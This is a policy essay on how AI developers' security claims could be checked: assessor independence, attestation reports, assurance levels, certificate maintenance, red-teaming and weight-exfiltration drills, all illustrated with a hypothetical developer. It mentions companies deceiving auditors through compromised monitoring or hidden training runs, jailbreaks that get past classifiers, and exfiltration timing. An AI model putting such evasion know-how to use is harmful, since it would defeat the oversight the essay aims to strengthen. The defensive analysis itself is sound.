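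Notice of model updates would also matter for the Act's deadlines. If Brightwater sells its first server before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that design to private employers without meeting Article 15. Switching to a new Larkfield model might count as a significant change in the design, especially if the rankings change. Brightwater could then lose its exemption because of an update it did not choose and cannot inspect.

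## Laboratories, attestation auditors and the independence of the assessor

Brightwater can ask Larkfield for records about its model, but it cannot check them itself, so it needs an assessor it can trust. The assessor could be a licensed laboratory working under a government certification body. Cloud companies more often hire attestation auditors, who follow accounting standards, and researchers have proposed specialised auditors for the leading AI companies. In all three cases the developer usually chooses and pays the assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient.

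### How each assessor would check the same claim

| Assessor | What they see | What they sign |
|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria laboratory | The product, its guidance and, at higher levels, its design and source code | A verdict on each requirement, which a certification body reviews before issuing a certificate |
| Attestation auditor | The company's description of its controls, and evidence about those controls | An opinion on whether the description is fair and the controls meet stated criteria |
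| Frontier AI auditor | Models, internal documents and staff and, at higher levels, the whole company | A conclusion about the company's risks, at a stated level of assurance |

Suppose Larkfield claims that no single administrator can export its weights. A laboratory would log in as one administrator and try to export them. An attestation auditor would start from a description written by Larkfield's managers, who formally assert that it is accurate, and then check it against evidence such as the approval settings and the log of past exports.

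*BSI C5*, by the audit firm BDO, explains that a Type 1 attestation report assesses the design of the controls, while a Type 2 report assesses whether they worked over a period. For a Type 2 report, the auditor might draw 25 of the 400 exports that Larkfield made that year and check each for two approvals. If four of the 400 had only one approval, the sample would have a 23% chance of including at least one of them. The laboratory would also miss these exports if it tested the store on a day when the approval rule was working. But it would probably notice a flaw that let an administrator approve the same request twice, even if nobody had exploited it yet and the log therefore contained no trace of it.

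METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published an attestation report on the platform where it runs its tests. The *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) follows SOC 2, a common American format for service companies. METR wrote the description of the platform, identified the risks and selected the criteria. In December the auditor, Insight Assurance, gave its opinion that the controls were suitably designed as of 1 August.

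That opinion holds only if METR's controls operated effectively and Amazon, which hosts the platform, applied certain controls of its own. The auditor did not check either condition. These conditions resemble a security target's assumptions about the operational environment. A reader told only that METR "has a SOC 2 report" could easily assume that someone had tried to break in.

### Germany's catalogue for AI cloud services

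Germany's BSI adapted attestation to AI in its *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021). The criteria cover security and robustness, performance and functionality, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability and bias, from development to operation. According to BSI's guide, *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, AIC4 covers bias only where it affects information security.

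AIC4 builds on C5, BSI's general catalogue for cloud security. For example, C5 requires a provider to manage its risks systematically, and AIC4 adds that the provider must include attacks specific to AI. Customers therefore usually need both reports. The audit firm KPMG, which sells AIC4 services, says a provider must already have a valid C5 attestation. BSI is less strict and in principle allows AIC4 to be combined with a comparable catalogue.

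C5 auditors follow ISAE 3000 (Revised), an international standard for assurance work, according to the audit firm Rödl & Partner (2025). BSI says AIC4 audits can work similarly, so a provider could get a report on design or on operation over a period. But BSI does not choose the auditors, take part in the audits or receive the reports, whereas a Common Criteria laboratory has to convince a certification body.

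The AIC4 criteria also require less of a safeguard than a laboratory test would. BSI considers it an open question how far anyone can audit the robustness of AI. A provider must therefore analyse what a lack of robustness could cause, take measures against it, and document how robust the service is and where its limits lie. Larkfield could apparently meet these requirements with a weak classifier if it documented the weakness honestly. BSI warns that having a report does not mean a service is robust enough for a particular use, and leaves that judgement to the customer.

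Few providers seem to have publicised an AIC4 report. Huawei's text recognition service passed an AIC4 evaluation in December, apparently of 2021, according to an announcement from MindSpore, Huawei's framework for building AI models. In Huawei's own tests, a model that finds text in images was only 66% accurate under attack. Huawei then developed defences that it says identify adversarial examples with over 95% accuracy. The announcement doesn't name an auditor, so it is unclear whether anyone outside Huawei checked these figures. MindSpore itself received a Common Criteria certificate at level 2 with additions in April 2022, but a certificate for a framework gives little evidence about the models built with it.

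By mid-2025 BSI had decided not to update AIC4, because international work on test criteria was still changing quickly. The catalogue focuses on methods such as random forests and deep neural networks, and does not explicitly cover reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily to train language models. No AIC4 certificate exists, although KPMG offers help with "AIC4 certification".

BSI has since moved closer to laboratory practice. Its *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025) suggests methods and tools for both technical tests and document reviews. A testing manager quoted in usd AG's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* calls this combination exemplary, though usd AG would earn money from the tests.

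### Four levels of assurance for AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors with access to confidential information verify leading developers' safety and security claims. The auditors would assess the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. For example, a developer might protect its public interface well but store its weights carelessly.

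They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could detect | What they could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with tests through the developer's interface and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Practices that differ from the documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with partial access to the model's internals, logs and interviews across the company | Negligence and cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
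| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access to all models and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Deception through compromised monitoring or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

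Common Criteria's assurance levels mostly describe how closely evaluators examine a product, while the AALs also describe how much the auditor trusts the company. At AAL-1, auditors largely accept what the company tells them, so Larkfield could answer a question about its administrators with a written statement. An AAL-2 auditor would look for direct evidence and might interview the administrators, but would still assume that Larkfield was not actively deceiving anyone. At AAL-4, several independent teams would assume that Larkfield might be actively deceiving them.

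The signed conclusions differ accordingly. In an example for AAL-1, auditors report that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with new cyberattacks. In an example for AAL-2, they report that they reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-year and considered AAL-4 still infeasible. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work well but would also gain from more demand for it.

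The proposal has no counterpart to the protection profile. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for these audits. An AAL therefore indicates how thoroughly the auditor examined Larkfield, but not what Larkfield had to achieve. Even an AAL-3 auditor would struggle to fail a company that had promised only "appropriate" protection for its weights. Using a protection profile for weight stores in the audit would fix this for at least that part of the company.

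### Why assessors may compete to be easy

In *Certification and Evaluation*, Anderson and Fuloria trace the weaknesses of Common Criteria to incentives. They start with a market for 100 used cars, half of them sound and worth $2,000, and half faulty and worth $1,000. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they might offer the average, $1,500. Owners of sound cars refuse to sell at that price, and soon most of the cars for sale are faulty. Certification is supposed to prevent this by letting buyers recognise the sound products.

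It works only if sound products can get a certificate more cheaply than faulty ones. Suppose a certificate brings a developer extra sales worth *B*, and getting one costs *c* for a sound product and *C* for a faulty one. Only the sound products will have certificates if

*c < B < C*.

A certificate for a weight store might be worth $1 million to the developer (*B*) and cost $300,000 to obtain if the store is sound (*c*). If the store is faulty and has to be rebuilt to pass, the cost (*C*) might be $2 million, so the developer will not seek a certificate. But if the laboratory overlooks the fault, *C* also falls to $300,000, and the certificate no longer distinguishes sound stores from faulty ones.

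Developers with faulty products would like a lenient laboratory, and those with sound products have little reason to avoid one, because a strict laboratory takes longer and the certificate looks the same. Buyers cannot judge the laboratories. Testing also has less predictable results than paperwork, so a laboratory that wants satisfied customers has reason to concentrate on documents. Anderson and Fuloria add that Common Criteria lets the writers of protection profiles emphasise the developer's procedures, whereas the higher levels of the earlier American criteria involved rigorous penetration testing.

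The best-known case concerns the terminals on which shoppers enter their bank card PINs. The industry described them as "Common Criteria Evaluated". A licensed laboratory had evaluated them against a profile that the banking industry wrote, which required that tampering with one terminal cost at least $25,000. Penetration tests showed that the two most common models were trivial to hack, and one of these was probably the device that attackers defeated with a paperclip. According to Anderson and Fuloria, the terminals were never certified, although Patel calls that device certified. The bankers' trade association kept the evaluation results and the laboratory's name secret, and GCHQ, the British agency that regulated the laboratories, disclaimed responsibility.

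Anderson and Fuloria knew of no laboratory that had ever lost its licence, however many flaws people later found in the products it had evaluated. They describe a dispute from the late 1990s over tachographs, the devices that record how long truck drivers have been on the road. Britain and Germany considered the French proposals insecure. The French had an English laboratory evaluate a profile that suited their industry. Britain could then object only by casting doubt on its own licensing system, so it let the French prevail.

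Practitioners made similar complaints. In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), Symantec's director of product certification said of Common Criteria, "We're just going through the motions." Vendors quoted in the article found the process too expensive, and security experts called it a paperwork drill.

This evidence makes capture plausible but does not show how common it is. Most of it is old and consists of selected cases and opinions. Laboratories can also miss flaws for innocent reasons, as may have happened with the certified security chips. A better test would be to give the same faulty product to laboratories chosen by the vendor and to others assigned by a regulator, and compare how many faults they found.

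### What might keep assessors honest

Under Common Criteria, a government certification body reviews the laboratory's work before issuing a certificate. The PIN terminal case provides some evidence that this review helps, because the failure occurred where the laboratory worked without it. But the certification body mostly reads the laboratory's report and may not notice that the laboratory skipped a test. The tachograph case also suggests that governments hesitate to discredit their own laboratories.

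Governments could do the evaluations themselves. The US National Security Agency did this under the older American criteria, so vendors did not pay their evaluator. But the process often took two to three years, and certified products lagged well behind the rest of the market. An AI model would be obsolete long before such an evaluation ended.

Shared profiles make it harder for vendors to choose a lenient laboratory, since every laboratory has to run the same tests. They help less if the industry writes the tests to suit itself. American standards for high-security locks required them to resist picking for a set time but did not mention bumping, which opens a lock with a cut-down key and a light blow. According to Anderson and Fuloria, the vendors had in effect written those standards, and most high-security locks on the market turned out to be easy to open.

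NIAP publishes its reports, which lets outsiders notice some omissions. Attestation reports usually go to a restricted group of readers. METR's report, for example, is intended only for customers, business partners, regulators and others with enough background knowledge, although METR has put it online.

Anderson and Fuloria put the most weight on liability, arguing that whoever pays for a failure should drive the certification. Power companies and factories lose money when someone sabotages their control systems, and they can make demands of their suppliers. Shell, for example, agreed to push for one private certificate in its purchasing requirements. By contrast, British banks used security claims about chip cards to shift the cost of fraud to merchants and customers, and card fraud rose by half in three years. The timing fits the argument but does not prove that the shift caused the rise.

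Liability can also discourage people from using certified products. European law presumed that a signature from a certified electronic device was valid, so owners could be liable for signatures they had never made, and hardly anyone bought the devices.

Anderson and Fuloria conclude that regulating the certifiers is probably a bad idea and that customers should choose among private ones. Fuloria's research had funding from ABB, which makes control systems and had obtained certificates from both private certifiers they discuss.

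Their solution fits model weights poorly. If a criminal group steals Larkfield's weights and uses them to plan attacks, most of the victims will not be Larkfield's customers. Customers such as Brightwater care more about whether the service works. Unless the law makes Larkfield pay for that harm, neither side of the sale has enough reason to want a strict assessor.

### Lessons from other American industries

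Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, examined how governments and industry groups enforce security standards. They studied seven American regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They found that a regime needs a capable lead organisation, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties or other means of enforcement. Regimes that were weak in any of these had lower compliance and more frequent security gaps.

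From this they developed four options for AI:

| Option | Who checks the developer | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards for high-risk developers | Government inspectors and penetration testers | High | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell to federal agencies | Outside assessors | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by industry | Outside assessors | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
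| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody is required to | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, but the four elements help explain what AIC4 lacks. It has requirements and a means of verification, but BSI does not oversee the audits or impose penalties. The American Common Criteria scheme is closest to authorisation for federal use, because its main incentive is access to government buyers. A developer that did not need those buyers could ignore the scheme.

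Mitch and colleagues suggest that strict government rules may be warranted if decision-makers believe that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but they do not recommend one option for every case. They consider the mandatory option the most likely to protect against foreign states. Under that option, compliance checks would include government penetration tests, while under self-regulation the government would only offer developers more access to such tests.

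### The assessor as a way in for thieves

A closer examination also gives more people access to secrets. If an auditor had a copy of Larkfield's weights, someone could steal them from the auditor, whose defences might be weaker than Larkfield's. Auditors who work for several developers might carry information from one to another.

METR's attestation report describes how an AI evaluator that then had about 30 staff protects information about unreleased models. METR classes the models' performance, identity and even existence as sensitive, and its protections include code names, encryption and short retention periods. Because the report was of Type 1, it provides no evidence that the controls worked over time.

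The simplest precaution is to keep the weights where they are and bring the assessor to them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices, and that different auditors examine different areas so that no one auditor sees everything.

But a developer that hosts the tests might learn which requests the auditors send and train its next model on them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that hide the tests from the developer and the weights from the auditor. Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute have tried this with secure enclaves on NVIDIA chips, but only for small systems that were not in commercial use. For a claim about the weight store, Larkfield would have less to hide from the auditor, because the export rule can be tested with a dummy file the same size as the weights.

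### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, outlines a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would embed evaluators in AI companies, with access much like an employee's. The law's other four principles are risk assessment, testing and auditing, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI.

In October, Anthropic voluntarily gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Under the criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess.

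METR published its first results under the arrangement in November, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, so readers know how much they have to take on trust, but they cannot check the reasoning.

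*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) had already argued in September that METR was too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares an office building with some of them. These ties do not show that METR's findings are wrong, and its openness about the redactions counts in its favour. But Anthropic's power to end the arrangement is a weakness that a law could remove.

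The small number of developers makes independence harder to achieve. In other fields, an auditor's independence is typically in question if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor whose only clients were five frontier developers paying equal fees would get 20% from each. It would need at least seven such clients to stay below 15%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could take on other work. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

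Anthropic's June 2026 framework for legislation would require developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and would use a rating and assignment system to stop them from shopping for a lenient one, The Decoder reported. Even if the developer still paid the fee, assignment would remove much of the evaluator's incentive to be lenient, because a strict evaluator would not lose its next job.

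A government agency could also carry out the assessments. In a comment on a proposed American framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that with only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Under that framework, the federal AI testing centre CAISI would have to evaluate models before release. But it could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so a short-staffed agency would be a weak check even if it were independent.

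*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been received coldly outside Anthropic. Their chances may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders have called for an AI bill but may face resistance from the White House.

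## One-time certificates and continuous testing

Even an independent assessor can report only on the system as it was during the assessment. Developers can try to extend an old certificate to each new version, or they can test the live system continuously without certifying it. Each approach provides evidence that the other lacks, so combining them may suit AI best.

### How quickly a certificate goes out of date

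Patel describes how a product drifts from its certified version and configuration once it is in use. When the developer releases a security patch, operators must either install it and leave the certified version, or stay certified and run software with a known flaw. Administrators also change settings, for example by enabling an old cipher suite for one customer or forgetting to switch off a troubleshooting mode, and they get no warning when they leave the evaluated configuration.

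AI products change especially fast. Anthropic published Claude Fable 5's system card on 9 June 2026, then changed the model's safeguards soon after the launch and again in August. By November the testing firm Artificial Analysis had published results for a newer model, Fable 5.2. OpenAI's models changed at a similar pace. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

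Evaluations can take years. Even a six-month evaluation of Fable 5 that began on 9 June would end on 9 December, and by then the certified version would already be out of date.

If a developer releases a new version every *R* months and an evaluation takes *E* months from the release, the certified version is current for a share of

1 − *E*/*R*

of the time, or never if *E* is at least as long as *R*. With a new model every five months, a six-month evaluation never catches up, while a two-month evaluation gives customers a certified current model 60% of the time. Neither would be fast enough for a classifier that changes every month.

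### Extending a certificate to a changed product

Common Criteria schemes already have a procedure for updates, called assurance continuity. CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025), from the Swedish certification body, describes it as a way to extend a certificate to an updated version without a completely new certification. The European Commission (2025) sets out these steps for EUCC:

1. The developer writes an impact analysis report, which describes each change, the evidence it affects and its effect on assurance.
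2. The certification body checks the report and classifies the change as minor or major.
3. If the change is minor, the certificate stays in force and the certification body adds a maintenance report.
4. If the change is major, the laboratory re-evaluates the product, reusing earlier results that still apply.

An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), defines a major change as one that "may adversely impact" the assurance expressed in the certificate. Its examples include fixes for exploitable vulnerabilities, so the most urgent changes normally need the slower procedure.

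If Larkfield retrained its model, the change would almost certainly be major, because retraining can alter the response to any request. Evaluators could reuse few of their test results on the model's behaviour. They could still reuse results about the surrounding code, such as whether every answer passes through the classifier.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose Larkfield may treat a classifier update as minor if it raises the miss rate on a test set of attacks by at most half a percentage point over the previous version. After ten such updates, the miss rate could be five percentage points higher. IPA, which runs the Japanese scheme, guards against this by requiring developers to check the total change since the first certified version. It also excludes new functions from maintenance, so Larkfield could not use maintenance to add a web browser to a certified chatbot.

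### Approving the patch process in advance

ISO/IEC TS 9569, published in November 2023 (ISO, 2023), moves some of the work to the first evaluation. A draft of the specification, ISO/IEC's *1st DTS 9569 Patch Management* (2022), requires the developer to document how it decides to release patches, tests them and notifies users. For each patch, the developer must update the evaluation evidence and write a report on the flaws, the changes and their effect on security.

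Evaluators check these procedures and try the update mechanism with a test patch. They can also watch how the developer fixes any flaws they find, but they do not necessarily evaluate the patched product. The draft lets certification bodies decide how to handle later patches. For example, they could offer a fast track for security fixes or accept such fixes by default. They could also require the laboratory to investigate why it missed a flaw.

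There is little public evidence about how well this works. A certifier from Germany's BSI and a laboratory manager were due to present the first practical experience at the 2026 International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC), but the abstract of their talk, *Using the ISO 9569 Patch Management Methodology in Practice* (2026), gives no results.

EUCC allows something similar. A developer can have its patch process certified along with the product. If a later patch fixes a confirmed critical vulnerability, the developer can deploy it immediately but must send it to the laboratory within five working days. The developer must also submit a patch for review if it makes a minor change agreed in advance. If a patch affects only functions outside the target of evaluation, the developer just has to report it to the certification body.

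The rule for critical patches would suit a classifier update that blocks a serious jailbreak, but not the scheduled release of a new model. Larkfield might ask to treat routine classifier retraining as a minor change agreed in advance, provided the new version passes a fixed set of tests. A fixed set would be better at checking for wrongly blocked requests than for missed attacks.

### When someone reports a flaw

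The European Commission requires EUCC certificate holders to watch for vulnerabilities and give outsiders a way to report them. The holder must analyse each potential vulnerability and, where applicable, score the effort needed to exploit it. If the vulnerability probably affects the product's conformity with its certificate, the holder must send a report to the authorities.

Suppose Larkfield has a certificate at level 3 of the vulnerability analysis, and a user reports a jailbreak that scores 18 points. Level 3 covers only attacks scoring up to 13, so the jailbreak counts as a residual vulnerability, which Larkfield must monitor but does not have to fix. If someone then posts the jailbreak online, anyone can copy it in a minute and the score may fall close to zero. Larkfield would then have to propose a fix, and if none were possible, the certification body would have to withdraw the certificate.

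It is unclear what would count as fixing a jailbreak, because a classifier update may block one wording and leave the model open to similar ones. If the certification body accepted such an update as a fix, Larkfield could keep its certificate by blocking each new wording as it was found. If the body required a fix for the general weakness, probably no developer of AI safeguards could keep a certificate for long.

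Even without a report, a national authority must check a risk-based sample of at least 4% of EUCC certificates each year. If it chose the 4% at random, a certificate would have less than a one in five chance of being checked within five years. An AI safeguard would probably need much more frequent checks.

### Fixed-time evaluation

Some schemes, such as France's CSPN and Germany's BSZ, limit how long an evaluation can take. Evaluators act as an attacker with specified skills and resources and try to break or get around the product's security features. According to ANSSI and BSI (2022), the developer cannot change the version during the evaluation, which helps the laboratory finish on schedule. EN 17640, the European standard behind BSZ, sets out estimates of the work for each task and specifies how skilled the evaluators must be (iTeh Standards, *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology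 for ICT products*, 2022).

A short evaluation is more likely to finish while the product is still current, but it may miss attacks that take longer to find. Suppose a jailbreak takes 570 hours to find on average, and every hour of work has the same chance of success. Evaluators with a budget of 200 hours would have about a 30% chance of finding one.

The existing methods would handle three changes at Larkfield roughly as follows:

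| Method | Retrained model | New classifier | Changed cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance or re-evaluation | Evaluators have to repeat most tests of behaviour | Tests of the routing still apply, but attack results do not | Replacing a server with an identical one is minor; a new way to log in is probably major |
| Approved patch process | Evaluators know how Larkfield tests a release, but not how the new model behaves | Larkfield can block a critical jailbreak immediately | Works well for fixes to ordinary software |
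| EUCC vulnerability handling | Applies if someone finds a flaw, but does not approve the new model | Larkfield must assess reported jailbreaks | Works well for known software flaws |
| Fixed-time evaluation | Has to start again for each model | May take longer than the classifier stays in use | Practical for a small part, such as the gateway |

All four methods suit the cluster best, because its components are ordinary software and hardware and engineers can usually trace what a change affects.

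### Testing without a certificate

Larkfield could instead keep attacking its own live system. A standing red team could test every new safeguard, and a monitoring team could look for misuse. Larkfield could also pay outsiders for jailbreaks through a bug bounty. Staff could run exfiltration drills in which they try to copy a dummy file out of the cluster without warning the people who watch for theft.

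These methods test the version customers are using, including any safeguards Larkfield changed yesterday. A laboratory can confirm that a large file transfer triggers an alert, and a drill can show whether staff respond to it at three in the morning. If a thief can send 10 gigabits per second, copying Larkfield's two terabytes takes 27 minutes, so a team that takes half an hour to respond is too late to prevent the theft.

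But drills give only limited statistical evidence. If Larkfield runs one every month for a year and detects all 12, it can say with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 22% of such attempts. Even that assumes the drills are independent and resemble real thefts. A state attacker might use a method nobody at Larkfield has thought of.

The main weakness of continuous testing is that it often has no fixed claim to test. If a red team finds a jailbreak, Larkfield can call this a useful discovery, and if the team finds none, Larkfield can call its safeguards strong. To make the test informative, Larkfield has to say beforehand which result would count as failure.

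Companies are also hard to compare because no shared profile sets the same test for them. One might offer $50,000 for a jailbreak that works on most questions about weapons, while another offers $1,000 for a single forbidden answer. The number of reports would depend on the reward, the rules and the testers' skill as well as the quality of the safeguards.

If a certification body suspends an EUCC certificate, the holder must tell its customers and the public why, leaving out only sensitive details. A suspension normally lasts up to 42 days, or up to a year with extensions. A company that runs a voluntary test, such as a bug bounty, can usually keep a bad result private unless it has committed to disclosing it.

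Larkfield could solve much of this with a public testing rule. For example, it could give an outside team 500 hours of testing time every three months, define in advance what counts as a universal jailbreak, and promise to publish the outcome within 30 days. But it could still abandon the programme after a bad result, so a contract or law would have to require it to continue.

### Certifying the process that makes each version

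Patel suggests that a scheme for constantly changing software could certify the development process and examine a sample of the resulting versions. It could instead certify a small, stable core and let the rest change. Patel considers both options open problems because each gives up part of what a certificate now means.

Germany is trying something close to the first option. Its certificates for health apps apply to a single version, so every change needs at least a maintenance procedure. According to *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2509300138*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, this requirement blocks urgent updates and makes patients less safe. The submission presents the manufacturers' side, but the delay it describes follows from the rule.

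BSI planned to start a pilot in February 2026 to certify how manufacturers develop software, according to Fiscal Solutions' *BSI Enables Faster Software Updates Without Recertification*. The certificate lasts three years, with annual audits. Certified manufacturers no longer have to recertify updates or notify BSI of them.

Larkfield could use a similar arrangement for its classifier. Auditors would check that Larkfield tests every update against an agreed set of attacks, investigates any loss of performance, and requires someone other than the update's author to approve the release. They would also test a few updates themselves. If Larkfield released 50 updates in a year and the auditors picked five at random, they would have a 10% chance of picking any particular bad update.

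The larger difficulty is that a careful process can still produce an unsafe model. A process certificate would therefore be weak evidence of how a new model behaves, although it could be evidence that nobody skipped the release tests.

### A certified core with continuous testing around it

The second option fits weight protection better. Larkfield could certify the key manager, the rule that two people must approve an export, and the gateway that limits outgoing data. These parts do roughly the same job whichever model the company runs. It could also certify the code that sends every answer through the classifier but leave the classifier itself outside the core.

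When EUCC evaluators approve a patch process, they must verify that changes outside the target of evaluation cannot affect the target's security. They could apply the same test here by replacing the classifier with a faulty one and checking that it cannot obtain the weight key or bypass the gateway.

Even a stable core can depend on the model. A gateway limited to 0.5 megabits per second would take about a year to leak Larkfield's two-terabyte file. If the next model is one terabyte, the same gateway could leak it in about six months. The certificate should therefore specify a minimum file size, or require Larkfield to lower the rate whenever the file shrinks.

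Patel also recommends giving products a command that reports whether they are in their evaluated configuration. Cryptographic modules have offered something similar for years. Larkfield's core could regularly produce a signed record of its software version, its settings, and the identity of the current model and classifier. An auditor could then detect an unapproved change within hours and match each red-team result to the version tested.

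This combination looks the most practical for AI. Evaluators would closely examine the parts that rarely change, while outside testers would keep attacking the learned parts under a published rule. Larkfield would still have to describe the two kinds of evidence separately.

### AI in the evaluation laboratory

Laboratories could also narrow the gap by working faster, and they may have to. In the abstract of *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products* (ICCC, 2026), officials from the Italian agency ACN warn that developers are using AI to build products that human evaluators struggle to analyse with the resources of a normal evaluation. They add that attackers can use AI to compare the old and patched versions of a program within minutes and look for new vulnerabilities. Operators who delay a patch to keep their certified version therefore take a greater risk than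 before.

The German laboratory TÜVIT has tried AI tools in its evaluations. ICCC's *Real-World Applications of AI in Common Criteria (for Labs and Vendors)* (2026) mentions successes and failures and stresses that Common Criteria demands reproducible work. When an AI tool finds a flaw, reproducing the result should be manageable, because the evaluator can save the attack and another laboratory can repeat it. A search that finds nothing is harder to reproduce, since the same tool might search differently the next time. The laboratory would need to record at least the model, its instructions and the length of the search.

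Mathematical proofs avoid much of this problem. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude, in a project with Theorem, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it found. Such work has historically taken experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

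An AI-written proof might show, for example, that the export software never releases the weights without two valid approvals, whatever sequence of requests it receives, while testing could cover only some sequences. An evaluator does not have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because a separate program checks every step. If the code changes, an AI can try to repair the proof and the checker can run again, which could make re-evaluation of Larkfield's core much faster.

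The evaluator would still have to check that the proof concerns the right property. One of the October results shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs or secrets that leak through a chip's electromagnetic emissions. Proofs help less with the classifier, because nobody has a mathematical definition of meaningful help with a weapon.

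### When an assumption expires

A certificate can lose its value even if the product never changes. Evaluators check that a chip performs an encryption or signature algorithm correctly, but they usually assume that the algorithm is secure. If someone breaks the algorithm, every product that uses it may become vulnerable at once.

This possibility became more pressing in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses they had found. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December, the companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

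EUCC handles this situation through re-assessment of the unchanged product. The laboratory that originally evaluated the product repeats the vulnerability analysis against current threats and collects new evidence about the development environment. If the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues a new one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the certification body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope.

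A laboratory cannot test for a weakness it does not know about. Keeping a weakness secret is reasonable while companies replace the vulnerable algorithm, since publishing the details could help attackers, but certificates may then stay in force even though a few people know that one of their assumptions is false. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

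The EUCC rules are a partial model for sharing this information. A certification body must tell its national authority enough to understand a vulnerability's effects, but not how to exploit it. The authority then shares the information with its counterparts in other EU countries, which can ask whether other certified products are affected. But these duties begin with the certificate holder. An AI company that discovers a weakness in a general algorithm may have no certificate, and so no duty under EUCC to report it.

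Larkfield could prepare by listing each algorithm its core relies on and making all of them replaceable. A new algorithm, like a new key, would not protect an encrypted copy that a thief already had. If competitors overtake the model within two years, encryption that lasts three years may be enough, unless the thief wants the model for a dangerous ability that remains useful after better models appear.
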